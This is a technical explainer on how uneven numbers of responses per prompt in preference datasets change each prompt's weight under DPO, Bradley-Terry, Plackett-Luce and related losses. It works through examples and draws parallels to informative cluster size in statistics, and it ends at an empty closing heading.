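# How unequal response counts per prompt skew what preference training teaches

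## What is preference data, and why do some prompts have more responses than others?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model toward answers that people like better. This normally comes after the model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. It uses preference data, which consists of prompts, two or more responses to each prompt, and a record of which responses were favoured. A prompt is whatever the model has to answer, whether a single question or a whole conversation up to the user's latest message. A response is one candidate answer. Either people or language models may write the responses, and either may judge them.

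Developers collect judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert argues in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people and AI judges find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. An annotator may rate each response, say from 1 to 5, or rank the responses from best to worst. Both ratings and rankings can be converted into preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. The label is only relative. Lambert points out that a model can still learn from a pair in which both responses are wrong, because one is less wrong than the other.

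### Two losses for a preference pair

The older way of using preference pairs goes through a reward model, which is a model (usually a language model with its last layer replaced) that gives each response a single score. Training it requires some link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952: the chance that people prefer response A to response B is the logistic function of the difference in scores. In the form that Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, use for training on forum votes, the loss for a pair in which people preferred A is

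loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose people preferred A to B, and the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model gives people's choice a probability of σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If people had preferred B, the probability would have been 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Training lowers the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, because the loss depends only on the difference.

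Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the pairs. It rests on a piece of algebra that Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, set out along the way to a different point. Start from the ordinary goal of reinforcement learning from feedback: find a model π that earns high reward r without drifting far from a frozen reference model π₀, where a number β sets the price of drifting. The best such π gives each response a probability proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β). Solve that for the reward, and r comes out as β · log(π/π₀) plus a constant that depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to one prompt share the constant, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The log-ratio can then stand where the reward model's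 score stood:

loss = −log σ( β · ( log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B)) ) ).

In an example with β = 0.1, training raises the log-probability of the preferred response A from −50 to −48, a log-ratio of +2, and lowers that of B from −45 to −48, a log-ratio of −3. The difference between the log-ratios is 5, and multiplying it by β gives 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. Before the first training step, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

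### From n responses to n(n−1)/2 pairs

Both losses take two responses at a time, so a developer whose dataset has longer lists must first split them into pairs. Let n be the response count, the number of scored or ranked responses the dataset holds for one prompt. Each response can be paired with n − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are n(n−1)/2 distinct pairs. Turning a ranking into all of its pairs is called pair expansion.

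Two responses to a prompt give 1 pair, three give 3, four give 6, ten give 45 and fifty give 1,225. Doubling the number of responses roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so even moderate differences in the number of responses matter. The labellers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

Scoring responses individually makes it easier to label many responses per prompt. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, gives this as one reason for using ratings. The annotators' work grows linearly with the number of responses, whereas it would grow quadratically if they compared every response with every other. This saves work only in labelling, because training with a pairwise loss still turns ten ratings into up to 45 pairs.

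### Forums, where readers set the count

The most uneven counts come from public forums, where a question is the prompt, the comments under it are the responses, and votes replace annotators' judgments. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* is the large open example, with 4.8 million preference pairs from 129 subject areas, 70 on Reddit and 59 on the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Because early comments collect votes by being visible for longer, the team kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score.

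Comments per post follow a Pareto distribution, with a few comments on most posts and a great many on a small number. Stanford NLP stopped collecting at 50 comments per Reddit post so that a relatively small number of posts would not dominate the data. It set no limit for StackExchange questions, which attract fewer answers. The Reddit cap removes only the most extreme counts, so much of the imbalance remains. Fifty comments can form 1,225 pairs, as many as 1,225 posts with two comments each. A capped post yields far fewer in practice because every pair has to pass the filters. The timing rule alone would remove about half of the pairs if votes had nothing to do with timing, and more than half given that early comments have an advantage. One post can still contribute several hundred pairs.

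The number of pairs also varies by topic. The first release, Stanford NLP's *SHP*, holds 385,563 pairs from 18 Reddit communities. The engineering forum supplies 62,888 of them and the social science forum 3,041. Four communities (engineering, cooking, baking, and one where people invite others to change their view) account for more than half of the total. Only part of this will reflect how many posts qualified in each community. The team collected at most 7,500 posts per community, so the engineering posts must average more than eight pairs each.

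Developers can make forum data less uneven by limiting how many pairs they take from each post. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early paper on training with forum votes, describes sampling one pair per Reddit post. Wang and colleagues likewise drew two of a post's responses at random, provided their net votes differed, and gathered about 15 million pairs from StackExchange. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took at most five pairs from each SHP post when they added that dataset to a reward model's training data.

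Without such a limit, the average number of answers is a poor guide to the number of pairs. In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), StackExchange questions have about 3.4 answers on average, after a filter removes those with fewer than two. If every question had exactly 3.4 answers, forming every possible pair would give about 4.1 pairs per question. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, any variation in answer counts raises the actual average above 4.1, and the extra pairs come from the questions with the most answers.

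### Conversation trees and return visits

Volunteers also produce uneven counts, even when a platform tries to steer them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAssistant, a public project in which more than 13,000 people wrote and judged conversations. Each conversation is a tree whose root is an opening prompt. Several volunteers may reply to the prompt as the assistant, others continue from those replies as the user, and so on down. Every user message with more than one reply, together with the conversation above it, is therefore a prompt in its own right. Volunteers ranked the competing replies, the project merged their rankings into one, and K replies became K(K−1)/2 comparisons for the reward model.

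Several things made the branches uneven. The settings for how many replies the platform requested changed during collection; the last published ones allow at most two per message. Moderators also deleted messages, which removed everything beneath them. Of 66,497 trees, only 10,968 were complete at release, and 52,159 consisted of an opening prompt with no replies yet. Trees also let one conversation enter training several times, once for each point where it branches. Lambert warns about a similar practice, unrolling a long conversation into many training prompts, which can bias the data if developers don't do it carefully.

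Expert annotation can also produce uneven response counts, though on a smaller scale. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) reports a dataset of 2,243 prompts in which nearly every prompt has one accepted response, usually written by an expert, and most have two or three rejected ones. Another 1.7 percent of prompts have more responses because annotators returned to them when the system offered a different set of models, and added new responses to the old ones. The effect on the pairs is mild because accepted responses are compared only with rejected ones. One accepted response and five rejected ones make five pairs, while pairing all six responses with one another would make fifteen.

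### Equal counts that do not stay equal

A developer who generates the responses can fix the count in advance. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17 for each of 63,967 prompts, collected one response from each model, and had GPT-4 score all four. Four responses make six pairs, so the dataset could have had 383,802 pairs, but the published total is 340,025, about 11 percent lower. This is probably because of ties, since two responses with the same score make no pair. Scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2 give six pairs, but 4, 4, 3 and 2 give five, and 4, 4, 4 and 2 give three. Prompts for which GPT-4 gave the same score to several responses therefore contribute fewer pairs, even though every prompt started with four responses. Duplicates have a similar effect. If two of the four responses are identical and the developer merges them, three pairs remain instead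 of six.

Quality filters can leave prompts with unequal numbers of responses, even if every prompt started with the same number. HelpSteer's creators generated four responses to every prompt, then discarded annotations that fell short of their criteria, which left 37,120 rated responses. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) used 35,331 records from this dataset, in which the number of responses varied by prompt. An experiment that needed four responses per prompt could keep only 7,497 prompts, so up to 15 percent of the records belonged to prompts with fewer than four.

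Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), avoided this with a small change to the filter. It used two responses per prompt, to spare the annotators effort, and kept a prompt only if the annotators agreed well enough on both. This left 10,681 prompts with exactly two responses each, but it also discarded some good ratings because the other response in the pair failed the filter.

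| Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Responses per prompt | Prompts | Preference pairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP-2 | Forum users | Varies widely; at most 50 on Reddit | Not comparable (forum posts) | 4.8 million | Stanford NLP |
| OpenAssistant | Mostly volunteers | Varies; at most 2 under the last settings | 10,968 complete trees, with several prompts in each | 17,966, by UltraFeedback's count | Kilcher and colleagues; Cui and colleagues |
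| Expert-written dataset of 2026 | Experts and models | Usually 3 or 4 | 2,243 | 5,386 | *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* |
| UltraFeedback | 17 models | 4 | 63,967 | 340,025 | Cui and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly models | 2 | 10,681 | At most 10,681 | Wang and colleagues |

The number of comparisons per prompt can change again when a dataset is prepared for training. *Helpful or Safe?* describes UltraFeedback as a widely used dataset whose most common form for DPO-style training has only one chosen-versus-rejected pair per prompt. One way to make such a version is to pair the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one. *preference datasets for dpo*, a collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, includes a version of that kind and a later one that keeps every rejected response for each chosen one. The same four responses can therefore enter training as one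 pair, three pairs or six, and readers can't tell which from the dataset's name alone.

### The question

These counts rarely reflect a decision about which prompts matter most. A Reddit post may gather fifty comments because it went up at a busy hour or because people like to argue about its subject, and an annotator may happen to return to an old prompt. Yet a developer who expands every list into pairs and trains on all of them gives that post hundreds of times as many training examples as a post with only a few comments. If busy posts also tend to be about particular subjects, and people want a different sort of answer on those subjects, the surplus could affect what the model learns to prefer everywhere else. Whether prompts and topics with more responses shape the model more than anyone intended depends first on how each training objective adds up its pairs.

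## How much weight does each training objective give a prompt with many responses?

A prompt's effective weight is its share of the total loss or total gradient during training. The gradient share matters more because the gradient sets the direction and size of each change to the model, but the loss share is easier to calculate and explains much of the pattern.

Let s be a response's score, which is the reward model's output or, in DPO, the log-ratio multiplied by β. Most of the objectives compared here depend only on the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. If those scores are equal, the loss depends only on how many responses the prompt has and how the objective combines them, so equal scores are a convenient point of comparison. DPO training also starts with equal scores.

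Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts, of which 90 have two responses and 10 have nine. The nine-response prompts make up 10% of the prompts and have 33% of the responses (90 of 270). After pair expansion, they account for 80% of the pairs (360 of 450).

### Adding up pairs or averaging them

The plainest objective applies the pairwise loss to every pair and adds up the results. For one prompt this gives

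loss = Σ −log σ(s_winner − s_loser), summed over all of its pairs.

When all responses to a prompt have equal scores, each pair adds log 2 to the loss, so a prompt with n responses adds n(n−1)/2 · log 2. That is 0.69 for two responses and 24.95 for nine, so one nine-response prompt adds as much as 36 two-response prompts. In a dataset of 90 two-response prompts and 10 nine-response prompts, the nine-response prompts supply 80% of the loss.

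A loss written as an average over prompts can still weight them unequally. In *LiPO*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) applied loss functions from search-engine research to preference training. They sum the pairwise loss over the pairs in each list, then average over prompts. In the 100-prompt example, this divides the total by 100, whereas pooled averaging divides it by 450. The nine-response prompts supply 80% of the total in both cases. The unequal weighting did not affect their results because every list in a given run had the same length. For the OpenAssistant data, they kept only prompts with exactly three ranked responses.

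The method that Liu and colleagues recommend, LiPO-λ, gives pairs unequal weights. It multiplies the loss for responses i and j by

Δ = |G_i − G_j| · |1/D_i − 1/D_j|,

where G is 2 to the power of the response's quality label, minus 1, and D is the logarithm of 1 plus the response's rank under the model's current scores. A pair counts for more if its labels are far apart and if one of its responses is near the top. Suppose the labels are each response's share of wins against the others (counting half a win against itself), and the model's nearly equal scores already put the responses in the right order. The nine-response prompts then have about 73% of the loss. The weighting mostly shifts attention among the pairs of one prompt and takes little away from the prompt as a whole.

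Per-prompt averaging divides each prompt's sum by its number of pairs before combining prompts:

loss = (2 / (n(n−1))) · Σ −log σ(s_winner − s_loser).

Every prompt now has a loss of log 2 at equal scores, whatever its response count, and the nine-response prompts contribute 10% of the total. In *GroupDPO*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) use an average of this kind for what they call the all-pairs objective. They sort the responses to each prompt into a positive set P and a negative set N and compare only across the two sets, so they divide by |P||N|. Nine responses split into four positives and five negatives make 20 such pairs instead of 36.

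Using just one pair per prompt also gives every prompt the same starting loss, log 2, whether it has two responses or nine. Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-Preference Optimization* that standard DPO implementations keep the most and least preferred responses to each prompt and discard the rest. A developer can also draw the pair at random. Leng and colleagues show that the gradient from one random positive-negative pair equals, on average, the gradient from averaging all such pairs, so random pairs weight prompts the same way as per-prompt averaging, but with more noise.

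### Ranking the whole list

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. Someone picks the best of n responses, then the best of the n−1 that remain, and so on. At each stage the chance of picking a response is proportional to exp(s). If s_1 is the score of the response that people ranked first, s_2 that of the second and so on, the loss is

loss = −Σ log [ exp(s_k) / (exp(s_k) + exp(s_(k+1)) + … + exp(s_n)) ], for k = 1 to n−1.

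The loss has n−1 terms because the final choice has only one response left. With two responses, it has one term and is the ordinary pairwise loss. DPO can also use this loss because the prompt-dependent constant cancels at every stage, as *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* notes.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) reached the same formula in a different way in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*. Their method, PRO, contrasts the best response with all the others, then drops it and repeats the contrast with the next best. They noticed afterwards that the result had the Plackett-Luce form.

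When all n responses have equal scores, their n! orderings are equally likely, so the ordering people chose has probability 1/n! and the loss is log n!. For nine responses the loss is 12.80, about 18 times the loss for two. The nine-response prompts account for 47% of the terms in the dataset (80 of 170) but 67% of the loss. The terms differ in size because picking the best of nine responses adds log 9, or 2.20, to the loss, while picking the better of the last two adds only 0.69.

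The Plackett-Luce loss therefore grows more slowly than the number of pairs but faster than the number of responses. A forum post with fifty comments has 1,225 times the loss of a post with two under pair expansion, and 214 times under Plackett-Luce.

Two datasets with the same number of annotated responses can still carry different weight in training. Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared datasets with equal numbers of annotated responses, arranged either as many prompts with two responses each or as half as many prompts with four. If a developer merged those two datasets and trained with the plain Plackett-Luce loss, the four-response dataset would supply 70% of the loss when all responses have equal scores.

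Two details of PRO complicate the comparison. It has no reference model and scores each response by its average log-probability per token, so the scores already differ at the first step and log n! is only a benchmark for the starting loss. PRO also adds a supervised term, which trains the model to reproduce the top-ranked response. Song and colleagues set its weight to 0.05(l−1)², where l is the length of the ranking, which gives 0.05 for two responses and 3.2 for nine.

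All rankings within each of their datasets had the same length, so the rule only set the balance between the two parts of the loss. Applying the rule prompt by prompt to the 100-prompt dataset would put 88% of the supervised term's weight on the nine-response prompts, a larger share than pair expansion gives them.

### Contrasting one response, or one set, with the rest

Some objectives make a single contrast per prompt. The softmax form sets one positive response against all the negatives together:

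loss = −log [ exp(s₊) / (exp(s₊) + Σ exp(s_j)) ], with the sum over the negatives.

At equal scores the loss is log(1 + |N|), where |N| is the number of negatives. One positive and eight negatives give a loss of log 9, or 2.20, so the nine-response prompts get 26% of the total. This is the first term of the Plackett-Luce loss, and without the other terms it grows slowly with the number of negatives. The post with fifty comments would have a loss only 5.6 times that of a post with two. When a prompt has several positives, Leng and colleagues compute this loss for each positive and take the average.

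*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single positive with a target distribution that gives each response a share of people's preference. The loss is the cross-entropy between those shares and the shares implied by the model's scores. If the model scores all n responses equally, each gets a share of 1/n, so the loss is log n whatever the target. The nine-response prompts again have 26% of the weight.

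Multi-Preference Optimization (MPO), the method of Gupta and colleagues, contrasts whole sets. It asks how likely it is that a response drawn in proportion to exp(s) comes from the positive set:

loss = −log [ Σ exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j) ], with i running over the positives and j over all responses.

When all scores are equal, the loss is log(n/|P|). If the two sets are the same size, the loss is log 2 for any n, as it is with per-prompt averaging. Nine responses can't be split evenly, but splitting them into four positives and five negatives gives a loss of 0.81 and a share of 12% for the ten prompts.

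When responses have numerical ratings, Gupta and colleagues' MPO separates them at the prompt's mean rating. If one response has a rating of 5 and the other eight have a 3, only one is above the mean, and the loss at equal scores is log 9, or 2.20. If eight have a 5 and one has a 3, the loss is log(9/8), or 0.12. Both prompts have nine responses, but the first has almost 19 times the weight of the second, so the distribution of ratings can matter more than the response count under MPO.

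A weighted version of MPO reduces this effect. It raises each response's score by a multiple of the distance between its rating and the mean, so a lone outlier, which is always furthest from the mean, gets the largest increase. With a multiplier of 1, the losses in the example change from 2.20 to 0.99 and from 0.12 to 0.47, so both move closer to log 2. *REFA* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same research group, instead multiplies the negative set's sum by a factor γ, which changes the loss at equal scores to log(1 + γ|N|/|P|). A single γ for the whole dataset also raises or lowers the loss for two-response prompts, so it barely changes the shares when the positive and negative sets are nearly equal in size.

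| Objective | Loss at equal scores | With two responses | With nine responses | Loss share of the ten nine-response prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled pairs | n(n−1)/2 · log 2 | 0.69 | 24.95 | 80% |
| Plackett-Luce | log n! | 0.69 | 12.80 | 67% |
| One positive against softmax-pooled negatives | log(1 + number of negatives) | 0.69 | 2.20 | 26% |
| MPO, four positives and five negatives | log(n / number of positives) | 0.69 | 0.81 | 12% |
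| All pairs, averaged per prompt | log 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 10% |
| Best-worst pair only | log 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 10% |

### Why the gradient share is different

A prompt can have a large loss but a small gradient. With the cross-entropy loss of Sun and colleagues, the gradient for each response depends on the gap between its target share and its current share. If people like all nine responses to a prompt equally and the model scores them equally, both shares are 1/9 for every response. The prompt then has a loss of 2.20 but no effect on the model.

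Something similar happens inside a ranked list. The derivative of the pairwise loss with respect to the score difference z is σ(z) − 1, which is −1/2 when the scores are equal. Each pair therefore pushes its winner up by 1/2 and its loser down by 1/2. The response ranked k-th wins n−k pairs and loses k−1, so the net push on it is (n + 1 − 2k)/2. For nine responses the pushes, from best to worst, are

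+4, +3, +2, +1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −4.

The fifth response wins four pairs and loses four, so its pushes cancel. Ignoring signs, the net pushes on the nine responses add up to 20, whereas the 36 pairs would give 36 if nothing cancelled. A two-response prompt has pushes of +1/2 and −1/2, whose sizes add up to 1. The ten nine-response prompts contribute 200 and the ninety two-response prompts contribute 90, so the nine-response prompts' share is 69% instead of 80%. For a prompt with n responses, the total push is n²/4 if n is even and (n²−1)/4 if n is odd, so it still grows with the square of the response count.

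The gap between the ten prompts' share of the loss and their share of the gradient is wider for Plackett-Luce. At equal scores, the pushes on the nine responses add up to 5.97 in absolute value, which gives the ten prompts 40% of the gradient compared with 67% of the loss. The worst response gets a downward push of 1.83, about twice the best response's upward push of 0.89, because it is among the losers at all eight stages. Each stage can add at most 2 to the total, so the total grows at most in proportion to the number of responses.

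| Objective | Total push for nine responses (two responses: 1) | Gradient share of the ten nine-response prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled pairs | 20 | 69% |
| Plackett-Luce | 5.97 | 40% |
| One positive against softmax-pooled negatives | 1.78 | 16% |
| MPO, four positives and five negatives | 1.11 | 11% |
| Best-worst pair only | 1 | 10% |
| All pairs, averaged per prompt | 0.56 | 6% |

Per-prompt averaging can give every prompt equal weight in the loss but not in the gradient. The nine-response prompts get less than 10% of the gradient, a smaller share than their number would suggest, because the average divides by all 36 pairs, including those whose pushes cancel. The version from Leng and colleagues avoids this when scores are equal. Each positive response wins all of its pairs and each negative response loses all of its pairs, so no pushes cancel and the total push is 1 for a set of any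 size.

These figures describe pushes on scores, but training changes parameters. In these objectives, the upward and downward pushes for a prompt add up to zero, so the prompt doesn't push the parameters toward a change that would raise all of its responses' scores equally. If the responses are approximate clones, meaning people value them almost equally because they are so alike, the model may also process them in nearly the same way. Their pushes would then largely cancel in their effect on the parameters, however many pairs they form. Leng and colleagues plotted the size of the gradient over training, but each prompt in those runs had the same number of responses, so the plots can't be used to tell how a prompt's effect on the parameters grows with its response count.

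### After the model has learned some of the pairs

The winner's and loser's scores are equal at the start of training. As the winner's score rises above the loser's, the push from their pair shrinks. Its size is σ(−z), where z is the winner's lead, so it falls from 0.5 at a lead of 0 to 0.27 at 1, 0.05 at 3 and 0.007 at 5. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls this factor a "dynamic, per-example importance weight". Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no further influence.

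The effect of a prompt with many responses depends on how far apart their scores become. Suppose the model has learned to score each response one point above the next in every list. The best and worst of nine responses are then eight points apart. Only pairs of neighbouring responses still push the scores noticeably, and much of that push cancels. The total push falls from 20 to 1.52 for a nine-response prompt, and from 1 to 0.54 for a two-response prompt. Under pooled averaging, the nine-response prompts then have 24% of the gradient, although they still have 57% of the loss. Under per-prompt averaging, they would have less than 1% of the gradient.

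Suppose instead that the nine scores are evenly spaced within a one-point range, while the scores in two-response lists are still one point apart. All 36 pairs then contribute substantially to the total, which is 14.58. Under pooled averaging, the nine-response prompts' share rises to 75%.

So the same response counts can give a prompt very different weights later in training. A prompt whose nine answers range from excellent to terrible soon loses most of its influence, while one with nine mediocre answers that differ only slightly keeps its influence longer, training the model on distinctions that people may barely care about. If the answers are near-clones, some of that influence again fails to reach the parameters. A training curve that shows only the loss could miss the change, since a prompt with well-separated answers has a share of the loss more than twice its share of the gradient.

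### How batches change the weights

Models train on small batches of the dataset and update after each one, usually using the average loss over the batch. Changing what the program averages over can change a prompt's weight, even if the data and the stated objective stay the same.

In the simplest case, a program expands every list of responses into pairs, shuffles all the pairs and takes a fixed number per batch. Every pair then has the same weight, so when all responses have equal scores, the nine-response prompts account for 80% of the loss, whatever the batch size.

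If the program puts whole prompts in a batch and averages over all their pairs, a prompt's weight depends on the other prompts in the batch. A batch of ten two-response prompts has 10 pairs, and each prompt has a tenth of the weight. Replacing one of them with a nine-response prompt raises the total to 45 pairs. The nine-response prompt then has 80% of the weight, and each two-response prompt has 1/45, less than a quarter of what it had before.

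Over a full pass through the dataset, the nine-response prompts' share of the weight depends on batch size. With one prompt per batch, each prompt's pairs are averaged separately, so the share is 10%, as in per-prompt averaging. Putting all 100 prompts in one batch gives pooled averaging and raises the share to 80%. With random batches of ten prompts, it is about 56% on average. About a third of those batches contain no nine-response prompt, so only two-response prompts contribute to those training steps.

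The order of the data also affects this weight. If all ten nine-response prompts land in the same batch of ten prompts, they fill one of the ten batches and their share falls back to 10%. This could happen if a program groups prompts with similar response counts to use memory more efficiently.

The number of processors can have the same effect. When several processors share a batch, each may average over its own pairs before the program combines the results. Ten processors with one prompt each would give every prompt equal weight, while a single processor with all ten would weight each prompt by its number of pairs. Moving a training run to different hardware could therefore change which prompts dominate, even if the batch size stays the same.

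Pair expansion can also accidentally drop the per-prompt correction. Leng and colleagues compare a version of their all-pairs objective that handles each prompt's responses together with one that first splits them into pairs, and treat the two as equivalent. They are equivalent in the efficiency tests, where all groups are the same size. When group sizes differ, the two agree only if each pair keeps its prompt's factor of 1/(|P||N|). A program that splits the lists and then takes a plain average over all pairs replaces per-prompt averaging with pooled averaging.

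Summing the pair losses in a batch, instead of averaging them, stops a prompt's weight from depending on the other prompts in its batch. But the gradient is then much larger for batches with many pairs, and training programs often cap the size of the gradient to keep learning stable. When a batch's gradient exceeds the cap, the program scales down the whole gradient, so the two-response prompts in that batch lose influence along with the nine-response prompt that caused the excess.

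## When does a prompt's weight change what the model learns?

The same ten prompts can supply 80% of the loss or 10% of it, depending on how a developer averages the pairs. This weighting changes what the model learns only if fitting those prompts better means fitting others worse. That happens when the prompts share parameters and people want different things on them, so the model can only reach a compromise, which the weights determine. If the model can fit every prompt's preferences separately, the weights affect how precisely and quickly it learns them, but not which preferences it eventually learns.

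### One coefficient for two topics

Suppose the 90 two-response prompts in the 100-prompt dataset are medical questions and the 10 nine-response prompts are cooking questions. People prefer the more cautious of the two answers in 90% of the medical pairs (81 of 90) but in only 20% of the cooking pairs (72 of 360). The response count is then an informative count, meaning it correlates with what people prefer on the prompt.

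Now take a reward model with a single adjustable number, w, which it adds to the score of the more cautious answer in each pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that when scores are a weighted sum of features, Bradley-Terry training reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Here there is only one feature. The model gives caution a probability of σ(w), and the loss is lowest when this equals p, the weighted share of pairs in which people chose caution:

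w = log( p / (1 − p) ).

Under pooled averaging, people chose the cautious answer in 153 of 450 pairs, so p is 34% and w is −0.66. Under per-prompt averaging, p is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20%, or 83%, and w changes sign to +1.59. The pooled model favours the less cautious answer to medical questions, which people prefer only 10% of the time. The per-prompt model favours the cautious answer to both medical and cooking questions, though people prefer it only 20% of the time for cooking.

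The coefficient's sign flips once the cooking prompts have more than four sevenths of the weight, which can happen with fewer than nine responses per prompt. Pooled averaging gives a coefficient of +0.13 with five responses to each cooking prompt and −0.15 with six, although nobody's preferences have changed.

An ordinary accuracy test could miss the problem because it weights prompts the same way the pooled model's training does. On new pairs with the same mix of topics, the pooled model picks the preferred answer 66% of the time and the per-prompt model 34%. If the developer averages accuracy within each prompt first, which matches the per-prompt model's weighting, the figures are 17% and 83%.

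For simplicity, the example treats the gap in caution as equal in every pair. In a real list of nine answers, the two extremes would differ more in caution than two neighbours would.

### When the model can tell the topics apart

If the model has separate caution coefficients for medical and cooking questions, it learns +2.20 and −1.39 respectively under either kind of averaging. The loss then splits into two parts that share no parameters, so multiplying one part by 36 makes it steeper without moving its minimum.

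*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives a more general version for DPO. If q is the chance that the data favour the first response in a pair, and g⁺ and g⁻ are the weights on the two possible labels, the best score difference for that pair is

log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( g⁺ / g⁻ ).

A prompt's response count multiplies both labels' weights by the same amount, so the second term is zero.

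That result fits each pair on its own. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, cover models whose parameters affect many pairs at once. They prove that, with enough data, DPO minimizes

Σ (number of comparisons of A and B on prompt x) · KL( true preference, model's preference ),

where the sum runs over all prompts and pairs, and KL is a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. If some setting of the parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly, every term is zero there and the counts make no difference. If no setting does, the counts determine which errors remain. Gopalan and colleagues consider this the normal case, since a language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and response.

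Their example has one prompt and three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The model has one parameter, α, and can only give the responses scores of about α, −α and 0, respectively. If the dataset compares every pair equally often, the best fit is α = −0.43, which correctly ranks the second response highest. With 50 comparisons of the first and third responses and 5 of each other pair, the best fit is α = +0.40, which wrongly ranks the first response highest. The imbalance is within a single prompt, but the formula treats pairs from different prompts the same way.

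Statisticians knew the general rule long before DPO. Shimodaira (2000) studied regression where the training inputs are distributed differently from those the model will meet later. Reweighting the training data helps if the model is misspecified, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and is unnecessary if the model can represent the true function. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extended this to kernel ridge regression, a family that includes very flexible models. If the true function lies outside the family, more data brings the model closer to the best available approximation, but the weights determine which approximation is best. The weights matter less for more flexible models because these can approximate the true function more closely.

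If people prefer caution equally often on every prompt, there is no skew to correct, and reweighting only makes the estimate less precise. Per-prompt averaging gives each medical pair 36 times the weight of a cooking pair, so its estimate from 450 pairs is only as precise as one from about 111 equally weighted pairs. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, although pairs from the same list are not. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems in which the model can represent the truth, no method improves on unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor.

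Telling topics apart does not help if people disagree about the same prompt. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes a case with several types of user where DPO ranks one response above another when a third makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but reverses the order when the third makes up 4%. Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B on conflicting opinions and found that DPO skewed toward the majority and learned minority preferences poorly. If prompts with long response lists supply most of the pairs, the majority in the data may come from only a handful of prompts.

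### Teeth, litters and hospitals

Medical statisticians call the same problem informative cluster size. A cluster is a group of related observations, such as one patient's teeth or, in preference data, one prompt's pairs. Its size is informative if it is related to the outcome. Seaman, Pavlou and Copas (2014), in *Methods for Observed-Cluster Inference When Cluster Size Is Informative*, give the example of dental patients, among whom those with fewer teeth tend to have less healthy ones. An average over all teeth therefore makes dental health look better than an average over patients does.

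*CRT-Estimands Framework* (Kahan, Bretz and colleagues, 2026) shows how far apart the two averages can be in a trial that assigns treatments to whole hospitals or schools. In its made-up population, the treatment effect is 5 in two clusters of 10 people and 1 in two clusters of 100. The average effect is 1.4 per person and 3 per cluster, and both figures are correct because they measure different things.

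Hoffman, Sen and Weinberg (2001), in *Within-cluster resampling*, proposed a way to get the answer for a typical cluster. Their method draws one observation at random from each cluster, analyses that small dataset, repeats this many times and averages the estimates. As Seaman and colleagues recount, Williamson and co-authors showed in 2003 that dividing each observation's weight by the size of its cluster gives an equivalent answer in large samples and takes much less computing. In preference training, drawing one random pair per prompt in each pass closely resembles the resampling, and per-prompt averaging corresponds to weighting by inverse cluster size.

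The two averages can be equal even when clusters differ in size. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* explains that, for a difference in means, they differ only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. In the caution example, the equivalent of a constant effect would be people favouring caution in 90% of the cooking pairs too. The shared coefficient would then be +2.20 under either average, despite the unequal counts.

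When log-odds such as the caution coefficient are estimated for combined groups, the result can differ from the average of the groups' separate values. Kahan and colleagues describe two clusters of equal size in which treatment multiplies the odds of an event by 9, while the odds ratio for the combined population is only 5.4. Similarly, averaging the two topic coefficients for caution in proportion to the number of prompts gives +1.84, but the shared coefficient under per-prompt averaging is +1.59. So even with the intended weights, the shared coefficient is not the average of what people want on each topic.

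### Which average should alignment use?

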